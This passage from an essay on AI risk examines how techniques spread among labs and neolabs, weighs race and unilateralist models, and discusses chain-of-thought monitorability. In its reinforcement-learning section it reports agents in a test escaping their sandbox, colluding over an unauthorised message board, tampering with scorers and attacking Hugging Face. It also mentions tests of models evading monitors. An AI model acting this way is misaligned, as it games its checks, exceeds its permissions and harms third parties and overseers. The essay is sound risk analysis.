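Neolabs are also less independent of one another than you would expect from their number. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolab founders who came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier developers combined. Nvidia owns shares in 34 of the 119 companies on Leonis Capital's list. Some research directions are already crowded. *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Noeri, led by two Stanford professors, raised 110 million dollars for self-improving AI in November 2026. Recursive Superintelligence, Discovery Loop and several others were already working on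 this, and OpenAI and Anthropic are spending far more to automate research themselves.

But researchers often leave because they disagree with their employer. According to Leonis Capital, new laboratories appear when researchers think an idea deserves more compute than their employer will give it. Before outside funding was available, they would have had to drop the idea or pursue it on a few chips. A company founded by a former DeepMind researcher to pursue a project that DeepMind declined is partly a new source of techniques, even if the founder learned everything at DeepMind.

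### Where earlier techniques began

The history of four important techniques gives some idea of how far discovery has spread. The dates are those of each technique's first public description in its modern form and of an early large-scale use by another organisation.

| Technique | First description | Early use elsewhere | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | OpenAI's first GPT model, June 2018 | 1 year |
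| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, June 2017 | Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Nearly 5 years |
| Sparse mixture-of-experts | Google, January 2017 | Wu Dao 2.0, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, June 2021 | Over 4 years |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Eight people wrote the Transformer paper while working at Google. They trained their largest model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight chips, which many universities could have afforded. The model's central component, attention, lets it pick out the relevant parts of a text. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, working mainly in Montreal, had introduced attention for neural translation in 2014. The Google team showed that a model could use it without the recurrent networks of earlier systems.

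In 2017, when OpenAI was about eighteen months old, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind first used human feedback to train deep networks on video games and simulated robots. OpenAI published its instruction-following language model nearly five years later, in early 2022. Most of that delay was the time it took to adapt the method to language models, which OpenAI did in several steps. Anthropic described a similar system within months. Dario Amodei, one of the method's inventors, had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic the year before.

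A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, so it takes less computation to run than an ordinary model of the same size. Four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Toronto proposed the basic idea in 1991. Google made it work at large scale in 2017, but such models were hard to train and worthwhile only at sizes few organisations could reach. Mistral, then less than a year old, helped make them popular when it released an open one in December 2023.

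DeepSeek copied reasoning models far faster. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems at length before answering, but it did not publish the method. DeepSeek's researchers found a method that worked. They gave a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, let it make many attempts, and rewarded those that ended correctly. This training led the model to produce long chains of reasoning and to go back and correct mistakes.

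Four examples are not enough to show that copying has sped up roughly tenfold. By 2024 several companies had strong language models ready for further training, whereas few groups in 2017 could have used a giant mixture-of-experts model. Reasoning was an obvious next step, and other developers were probably working on it before o1 appeared. If so, DeepSeek's success was partly an independent discovery. If two groups reached the same method within months of each other, it would be very hard for either to hold it back.

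The automated research loop, a technique of 2026, has no clear inventor. AI agents propose a change to a model or its software, test it, and use the result to choose the next change. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve did a version of this in 2025. According to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026), Discovery Loop was running such loops with a team of 43 by December 2026. A group that small can do this because it can rent access to a model that others spent billions of dollars developing. But it depends on those developers, who could raise their prices or withdraw access.

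### Small teams and new organisations

None of these techniques came from a small, new company working alone. Google developed two of them in their modern form, and OpenAI helped develop two. Universities supplied earlier ideas for attention and mixtures of experts. Newer organisations, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, mainly made techniques cheaper or easier to use, and published enough for others to follow. But OpenAI was itself new in 2017, so a young laboratory with enough money can become a source of new techniques within two years.

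Company size and team size are different things. Google had tens of thousands of employees when eight people wrote the Transformer paper. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans studied team size in more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption score:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores close to 1, and one that later authors treat as an addition to earlier work scores close to −1. If ten later works cite only the paper, five cite both and five cite only its references, D is 0.25.

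Wu and colleagues found that as team size rose from one person to fifty, disruptiveness fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software. Most of the effect remained when they compared the same people's work in smaller and larger teams, so it isn't simply due to unusual people preferring to work alone. Larger teams did more to develop existing ideas.

This favours the neolabs' view that a few dozen people can find what thousands have missed. Ben Spector of Flapping Airplanes says much the same about small teams of brilliant young people. But citations are an indirect measure of originality, and a paper's score moves towards zero when it has many references, because more later papers will then cite at least one of them. The data also end in 2014, before AI experiments became so expensive. Today a small team with an important idea may still need a large company's chips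 to test its value.

### How techniques leave the organisation that found them

Techniques used to spread mainly through papers. The Transformer paper described the design in enough detail for any competent group to rebuild it, and Google also released code. Developers now share much less. In 2020, they released about as many notable models with open-source code as without any training code. In 2025, they released 80 of the 95 notable models without any training code and only four with open-source code. Laura Bratton reported in The Information in June 2026 that frontier companies had been publishing less of their research.

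Secrecy makes staff more valuable for what they know. A researcher who leaves OpenAI can't legally take its code, but will remember which ideas worked and, often more usefully, which ones failed after months of work, which papers seldom report. California, where many of the leading developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Researchers also move back to the large companies. Thinking Machines lost two of its founders to OpenAI in January 2026 and another to Meta a few months earlier.

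Techniques can spread through open models even when no researchers move. Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can see its architecture and train it further. The weights do not reveal how the developer trained the model, but other models can gain some of its abilities by training on its answers. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions to hundreds of thousands of problems, then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on those solutions. The smaller models became much better at reasoning without any reinforcement learning of their own. This method, called distillation, is far cheaper than repeating the original work.

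The investment firm NEA claims in *The AI Neolab Wild West* that open models have reproduced every architectural advance of the past three years. That may be true of the publicly known advances, but outsiders would not know about one that a company kept secret and nobody copied.

Even a company that doesn't publish its methods reveals something about them when it releases a product. When OpenAI released o1, it published charts showing that the model's scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think. Competitors still had to work out the details, but they now knew that the approach worked and that spending more on it would improve results, which made it much less risky to try.

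## Which new techniques would raise the risk

In the fourth premise, a risky technique is one that makes serious harm more likely if developers adopt it with the precautions now in use. Whether a technique is risky therefore depends as much on the precautions as on the technique. A training method that makes AI agents more persistent may do no damage at a company that monitors everything its agents do, but a lot of damage at one that doesn't. The same method can stop being risky once better precautions become normal.

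### Four kinds of risky technique

Some techniques make a dangerous capability affordable to more people. If a new method cuts the cost of training a model that can break into other people's computers from a billion dollars to ten million, the number of organisations able to build one rises from three to hundreds, and some of them will help criminals. Distillation already has this effect on a smaller scale.

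Other techniques make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow. Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps in ordinary language, called the chain of thought. Developers use other AI models to search these steps for signs of cheating or deception. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this form of oversight is fragile. The steps may become less readable when training rewards only the final answer, especially if developers scale that training up. New architectures could also move much of the reasoning out of text.

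In latent reasoning, a model passes sets of numbers from one step to the next instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes this as trading a readable chain of reasoning for efficiency. Researchers can still learn something from the numbers. The paper cites an experiment in which a probe of a model's internal states detected misaligned reasoning even when the answer looked harmless. But researchers had deliberately planted a fault in that model, and an unknown fault would be harder to look for.

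The issue became practical in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run their internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than that other companies might follow its example and take the method further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, called for an industry-wide standard.

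OpenAI's tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow Astra's reasoning, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports, though looping may not be the cause. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade its monitors. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so a model can apparently behave better and still be harder to check.

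Techniques can also make systems pursue goals over long periods without supervision. A person can check each answer from a chatbot, but an agent that works for three days may take thousands of actions between checks. Suppose each action has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful action is then about 0.2 per cent in a task of 20 actions and 39 per cent in a task of 5,000.

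Techniques that speed up AI research, such as the automated research loop, raise risk less directly, by bringing forward the discovery of other risky techniques and leaving less time to prepare for them. A six-month safety test is useful if a new generation of models appears every year, but not if one appears every three months.

### Drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, and Bostrom thinks this was luck rather than care.

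Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have had the same idea. Explaining the danger to them would have spread the knowledge further. If the American government had banned nuclear physics, students would have speculated about the reason until some worked it out, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery independently. Keeping such a discovery secret becomes harder as a field grows.

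Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present condition, in which states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

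Premise 4 of the argument about AI would be true even if researchers found only a dark grey ball, such as a technique that causes a large accident, rather than a black one.

The more techniques researchers draw from the urn, the more likely they are to draw a dangerous one. If each major technique independently has a 2 per cent chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one of ten is dangerous is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18 per cent. With fifty techniques, it is 64 per cent. The 2 per cent is only an illustration, because no one has a long enough record of techniques to estimate the real figure. At 0.2 per cent, the chance would be about 2 per cent with ten techniques and 10 per cent with fifty. *Drawing blanks and winning* (Engler and Fischer, 2024) also uses the urn to put numbers on catastrophic risk.

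The risks of new AI techniques are not independent, because new techniques usually build on older ones and share their weaknesses. For the same average risk, this makes it less likely that any technique will be dangerous, but raises the number to expect if any are. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the current line of research is hazardous, and that each new technique would then have a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. Otherwise, none will be. The average risk is still 2 per cent per technique, but the chance of at least one dangerous technique among fifty is about 20 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if the risks were independent. If the line of research is hazardous, though, we should expect five dangerous techniques among the fifty, rather than one.

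Researchers also choose what to look for, so their draws from Bostrom's urn are not random. Companies want systems that cost less and can work longer without help, and both goals can lead to risky techniques. A technique that developers seek may therefore be more dangerous than one picked at random. Developers can also examine a technique before they use it widely, which Bostrom's image leaves out. This works best when the danger already appears in small models, but some dangers appear only when a model is capable enough to exploit them.

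The order in which techniques are discovered also matters. Bostrom points out that a period of vulnerability can end when protection becomes affordable. A cheap way to build hacking agents would do much less harm if software developers had already used similar agents to fix their own programs.

### Reinforcement learning as a test case

Reinforcement learning for reasoning and long tasks shows how a useful technique can cause new failures. Language models could already imitate human solutions, but rewards for correct results taught them to use tools and keep working until they succeeded.

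Rewarding a model for a result reinforces any way of getting it, including cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the problem is older than language models. About a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. More capable models find more elaborate cheats, such as searching for hidden files or for the program that grades their work.

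OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The model could solve difficult, open-ended problems, but its persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests and monitoring in response, and then restored limited access.

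A much more serious failure became public that same month. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models found ways to communicate with one another and get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

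OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives evidence that training contributed. Complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and the training then reinforced it. The agents also rarely gave up. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents' persistence did the most damage on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution.

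Reinforcement learning on single tasks contributed to the unauthorised communication, but OpenAI believes the communication began when it trained models to divide work among several agents. Some of these models then looked for ways to collaborate in settings where they were supposed to work alone.

These tests also ran without the usual precautions. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were off, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, adding the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. These are OpenAI's own findings, which METR and Redwood did not check. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 27 June led staff to an improvised message board, but they decided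 not to stop the evaluation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face while it was happening.

A technique is risky if it is dangerous with the precautions developers actually use. One of the world's richest developers was not using its best precautions here, so the technique counts as risky, even though a sceptic could fairly blame management instead. OpenAI also expects other models, including open ones that anyone can download, to reach similar capabilities soon, and their users may run them without any monitoring.

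However, reinforcement learning had also taught the models to reason at length, and their written reasoning let investigators work out why agents had joined the attack. Some agents declined to take part and gave ethical reasons. If OpenAI had used a technique that hid the reasoning, the same attack would have been harder to detect and explain.

### A simpler paradigm that nobody has found

Astra and the agents behind the July incident are all built on large language models. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from other kinds of AI. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually discover a simpler and far more powerful way for machines to learn.

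Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and that one design, unchanged, let people invent farming, science and rockets. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text, so he expects them to stall near the limit of existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. That would be hard at first, but he thinks a system that could reach human level this way would pass it with little further work.

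Byrnes guesses that one consumer graphics chip would be enough to train such a system. Getting from an unimpressive early version to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. At the upper end, fifteen people could do it in two years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same advance takes millions of person-years. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could use it, so governments that watched only the largest data centres would gain little protection.

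If Byrnes is right, the danger depends far more on how many people are trying unusual ideas than on how much developers spend on chips. He worries about researchers who test small models and publish the results. Some of them present their work as safer than language models, and he fears that campaigns against language models could unintentionally help them.

There is good reason to think better learning methods exist. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that people seem to learn from several orders of magnitude less data than neural networks need, and that nobody has a good explanation for this. But even if a better method exists, it may be hard to find, and a small group may be unlikely to find it suddenly.

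A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies to Byrnes that language models also have a fairly simple core. Someone could explain most of it in a 30-page guide, yet it took years of research to reach today's systems. The commenter also suggests that developers could combine a new paradigm with language models, which would make progress more gradual. This is a strong reply because a simple idea can still take a lot of work to make useful. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and that he can't see what it would be. That is fairly weak evidence of a sudden jump, since obstacles in machine learning often become visible only when people try to build something.

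Other commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about what past research implies. One points out that several alternative architectures have matched the Transformer without doing much better, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replies that these architectures may all have the same limit because they take the same overall approach. A third thinks it is fairly uncontroversial that today's methods are far from the limit of efficiency, but says the idea of a sudden discovery by a small group rests on Byrnes's intuition.

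Commenters also disagree about timing. One sees no reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding its core algorithm. Another replies that experiments using roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime have only recently become affordable. By that commenter's estimate, this much computation now costs about 200,000 dollars and may cost 30,000 in five years. Even so, the second commenter would not put the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25 per cent on these grounds alone.

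*New Paradigms Won't Save You* takes a middle position and treats AI methods as a family tree. Human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. A "new paradigm" could therefore be a close relative of today's systems, in which case some existing safety research would still apply and the large developers would be well placed to adopt the new method.

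Byrnes's full scenario requires the new method to be cheap, sudden and vastly more powerful. Each requirement makes the scenario less likely, but a method that only made training a hundred times cheaper would still raise the risk, because many more groups could use it.

### How one technique can reduce risk and raise it

New techniques can also make AI safer. After the July incident, OpenAI expanded training that rewards a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. The training uses reinforcement learning to correct behaviour that earlier reinforcement learning had encouraged. It may work well against failures like those in July, though OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble them.

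The longest-running dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He wanted a basic way to train models according to human judgement so that researchers could study the harder problems that remained, such as how a model might learn to mislead the people who judge it. More ambitious safety proposals also rely on learning from expensive human judgements, and he thought researchers would learn more by building a simple version than by only predicting its faults.

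He believed that the method had done little harm by speeding up progress. He thought other companies would have developed it anyway as models became more useful, and that there were too few safety researchers to account for much of the progress in AI. His rough guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He added that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then caught up more abruptly.

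Christiano's critics pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released shortly before. One of them estimated that ChatGPT added 10 billion dollars to investment in capabilities research by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed most of this effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that the free and convenient chat interface mattered more, and that ordinary training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

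Once the two sides compared definitions, their numbers were closer than they had seemed. The critic assumed total AI investment of 200 to 500 billion dollars a year, so 10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that this was plausible and guessed that such an increase would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. The critic thought money attracted by ChatGPT would speed up progress perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go to companies trying to build human-level AI.

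The disagreement was partly about whether a substitute for human feedback would have worked. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* notes that human feedback allowed a model with 1.3 billion parameters to match one with 175 billion, a large gain for anyone selling a chatbot. The critic also pointed to Sydney, the aggressive chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine Bing in early 2023. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, and the critic considered it commercially unviable. If the guess was right, the method considerably affected whether companies could sell chatbots. But one product, whose training outsiders had to guess at, can't show whether a substitute would have worked.

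Another critic argued that Christiano's work did little for safety if other people would have developed the method anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter even if it would have happened eventually. He also said that any harm from speeding up capabilities had to be weighed against the benefits to safety, and did not automatically exceed them.

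Christiano's argument is logically stronger, but it also applies to risky techniques. A developer who brings one forward by a year makes a difference, even if a competitor would eventually have found it.

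## Why more developers could mean less care

Part of the argument's fourth premise is that careless use becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. This could happen in two ways. First, even if every developer means well, a larger group is more likely to include one that wrongly believes a dangerous technique is safe, though better information can correct this mistake. Second, competition may push developers into risks that each would avoid if it were alone. This can happen even if they all judge the danger correctly, so better information would not necessarily prevent it.

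### The most optimistic judgement

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers groups in which any member can take some action alone and all members want only the common good. If each member relies on her own judgement, the group acts more often than it should. The action goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

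Suppose a technique is dangerous, and each developer has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one developer uses it is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five and 64 per cent with twenty, even though each developer is as careful as before.

Real errors are not independent, because developers run similar tests, read the same papers and hire one another's staff. If they all relied on one flawed test, they would all be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one uses the technique would stay at 5 per cent however many there were. If errors are partly shared, the chance falls in between. Suppose there is a 2.5 per cent chance that common evidence misleads everyone, and that otherwise each developer has about a 2.6 per cent chance of making its own mistake. Each is still wrong 5 per cent of the time,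 but the chance that at least one of twenty uses the technique is 42 per cent.

Developers can also pool their judgements. If five developers with independent errors voted and all obeyed the majority, they would use the dangerous technique about 0.1 per cent of the time, compared with a 23 per cent chance that at least one would use it if each decided alone. Similar judgement weakens the curse, but it also makes voting, the most obvious remedy, less effective, and a vote achieves nothing if all five rely on the same flawed test.

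Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages members of such a group from acting alone. Members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can adjust her estimate to allow for the chance that she is the optimistic one. They can also defer to a majority vote or an institution, even when they disagree with it.

A developer can sometimes correct its estimate of a technique's danger by noticing what other developers have done. Suppose three developers each judge techniques correctly 95 per cent of the time, and half of all new techniques are dangerous. A developer that judges a technique safe would, on its own judgment alone, put the chance of danger at 5 per cent. If it learns that both of the others judged the technique dangerous, the chance rises to 95 per cent. The developer might be able to infer this from their decision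 not to use the technique, although that decision is weaker evidence if they may never have looked at it.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse need not affect every group of agents, since agents who understand it can allow for it. That is true in principle, but some AI developers seem unlikely to allow for it. People who found a neolab have often left an employer that rejected their idea, so they may be unusually unwilling to treat other people's restraint as evidence against it.

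The principle of conformity also has drawbacks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support it. Many advances began with someone whom most people at the time would have stopped. If all twenty developers had to agree, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe technique dangerous, the group would block that technique 64 per cent of the time. These are strong objections to making conformity a general rule, but they are weaker for techniques that could cause irreversible harm to everyone, because most of history's mistaken pioneers could do only limited damage.

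### A race to finish first

The unilateralist's curse would disappear if developers never misjudged a technique, but a race could still make them careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish building their AIs.

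How much a team minds losing depends on its enmity, e, towards the others. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The team hardly cares who wins when e is close to 0, but when e is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

What teams know affects how much safety they choose. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers the safety each one chooses, because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in n, while the advantage it gains by cutting them does not shrink as teams join.

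If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own to overtake it. The leader can therefore take full precautions if its lead is large, but takes none if it has no lead.

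The probabilities of disaster below follow from these formulas when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

*Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information about teams' progress can do harm. A team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its lead is small can take fewer precautions without losing it.

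Extra teams do not always raise the risk. They do most harm when taking risks matters more than skill. If skill matters a great deal and teams don't much mind losing, a newcomer may be skilled enough to win while taking full precautions. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, and each team knowing only its own capability, the risk falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 3.1 per cent with three, then rises to 4.0 per cent with five. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, as many as eight teams take full precautions at these values, so going from two to eight adds no risk.

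In the model, each team makes one decision, and the race ends with a single winner. AI developers have so far released a long series of systems, and they can change their plans when a rival speeds up or slows down.

### When companies can respond to each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can change speed at any time. Each chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, also between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen only if the more capable company goes beyond what safety knowledge can handle, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, a company's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β.

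The outcome depends on how dangerous a race would be. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as bad as it is in their model.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies cannot keep to a safe pace indefinitely, because either would gain by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable.
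- Above (1 − g)α, a permanent full-speed race is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

In the middle range, each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a company with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up. If the rival will then slow down too, both do better than in a race. If the rival will keep racing, slowing down first leaves the leader about 1.5 per cent worse off than racing immediately, so both companies can end up in a race that neither wants.

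This model is more hopeful than the race to a finish line, because self-interest alone can sometimes hold both companies back. But it does so only when they believe a race would be dangerous enough to their own profits. They ignore harm to everyone else unless they choose to care about it. The model also assumes that the two companies agree about the size of the danger, while real developers do not. If the most optimistic developer wrongly thinks the risk is too low to justify slowing down, it could start a race that the others feel forced to join.

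Information about rivals helps sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because companies keep watching each other and can respond to a rival's racing by racing too. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite effect because their teams decide only once, so news of a close rival only encourages them to cut corners. If new capabilities stay hidden for a time L, a company can race unnoticed and gain a lead of L(1 − g). With g at 0.5, six hidden months give it a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In much of the middle range, companies stop pacing once the delay passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the delay by tracking its unreleased models.

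Real developers compete repeatedly, so the second account of information seems closer to their situation. The first account could still apply near the end, if developers believed that whoever first reached some level of capability would stay ahead permanently.

### How much faster a race might go

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race among three laboratories during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory spends 5 per cent of its compute on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between capabilities research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, the laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves the odds of winning it.

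Most of the key figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which illustrated its proposals with a full-speed period of 18 months and a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Gan assumed that racing laboratories would put half their compute into capabilities research, and calculated that for them to choose this, a one-year lead must multiply a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

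In the model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the cumulative hazard (roughly the probability of catastrophe, when that is small) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate (how much they dislike waiting), κ is the strength of the advantage from a head start, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With three laboratories, the first term is 0.75 per cent, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard it adds. The second term, the gain from taking the prize from rivals, is 7.5 per cent. Under a rule that bound all three, a month's delay would be justified for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent.

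| Situation | Compute spent on capabilities research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

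The third laboratory raises the risk much more than the fourth and fifth do. For these figures, Gan divided a fixed hazard among the laboratories, so an extra one adds risk only by changing how fast they all work. Gan also tried giving each laboratory its own hazard. Each laboratory may then do less research as others join, but the total risk still rose with every added laboratory, from one to five.

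This model cannot predict how fast laboratories will go, because Gan assumed the racing speed. The comparisons also depend on the assumptions. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, which leaves much less at stake. AI researchers' median estimates in surveys have been 5 to 10 per cent for this kind of outcome, though not for a full-speed race in particular. It is also hard to say how much of the danger comes from competition for the prize, because the result depends on the order in which changes are made. In the main case, removing the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule, but removing it after laboratories take full account of their own hazard closes only 39 per cent.

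If one laboratory alone slows to the pace a common rule would set, it reduces the probability of catastrophe by about a quarter as much as the rule would. Its two rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of compute, and the probability falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

The spread of techniques to more places may not always add to risk. In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. In reality, laboratories publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also covers only loss of control over AI, not criminals' misuse of the published techniques.

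### How much safety a lead can buy

Both kinds of race model suggest that a developer with a lead could give up some of it for safety. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* whether a regulator could promise both to cap the monthly danger and never to delay an advance by more than a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

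Gan's scenario again assumes 18 months at full speed and a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Without new safety knowledge, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take about 17 months in total. Since 30 months are available, the promise looks feasible. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

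One policy that can work is to spend a year only on safety research and then repeat the original development schedule. Compute quadruples during that year, so capabilities research then needs only an eighth of the compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 per cent as productive as assumed, and at that level it leaves an 8 per cent probability of catastrophe. Customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and it is hard to imagine a company accepting that. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces this kind of hazard, so a regulator could not know in advance whether the policy would work.

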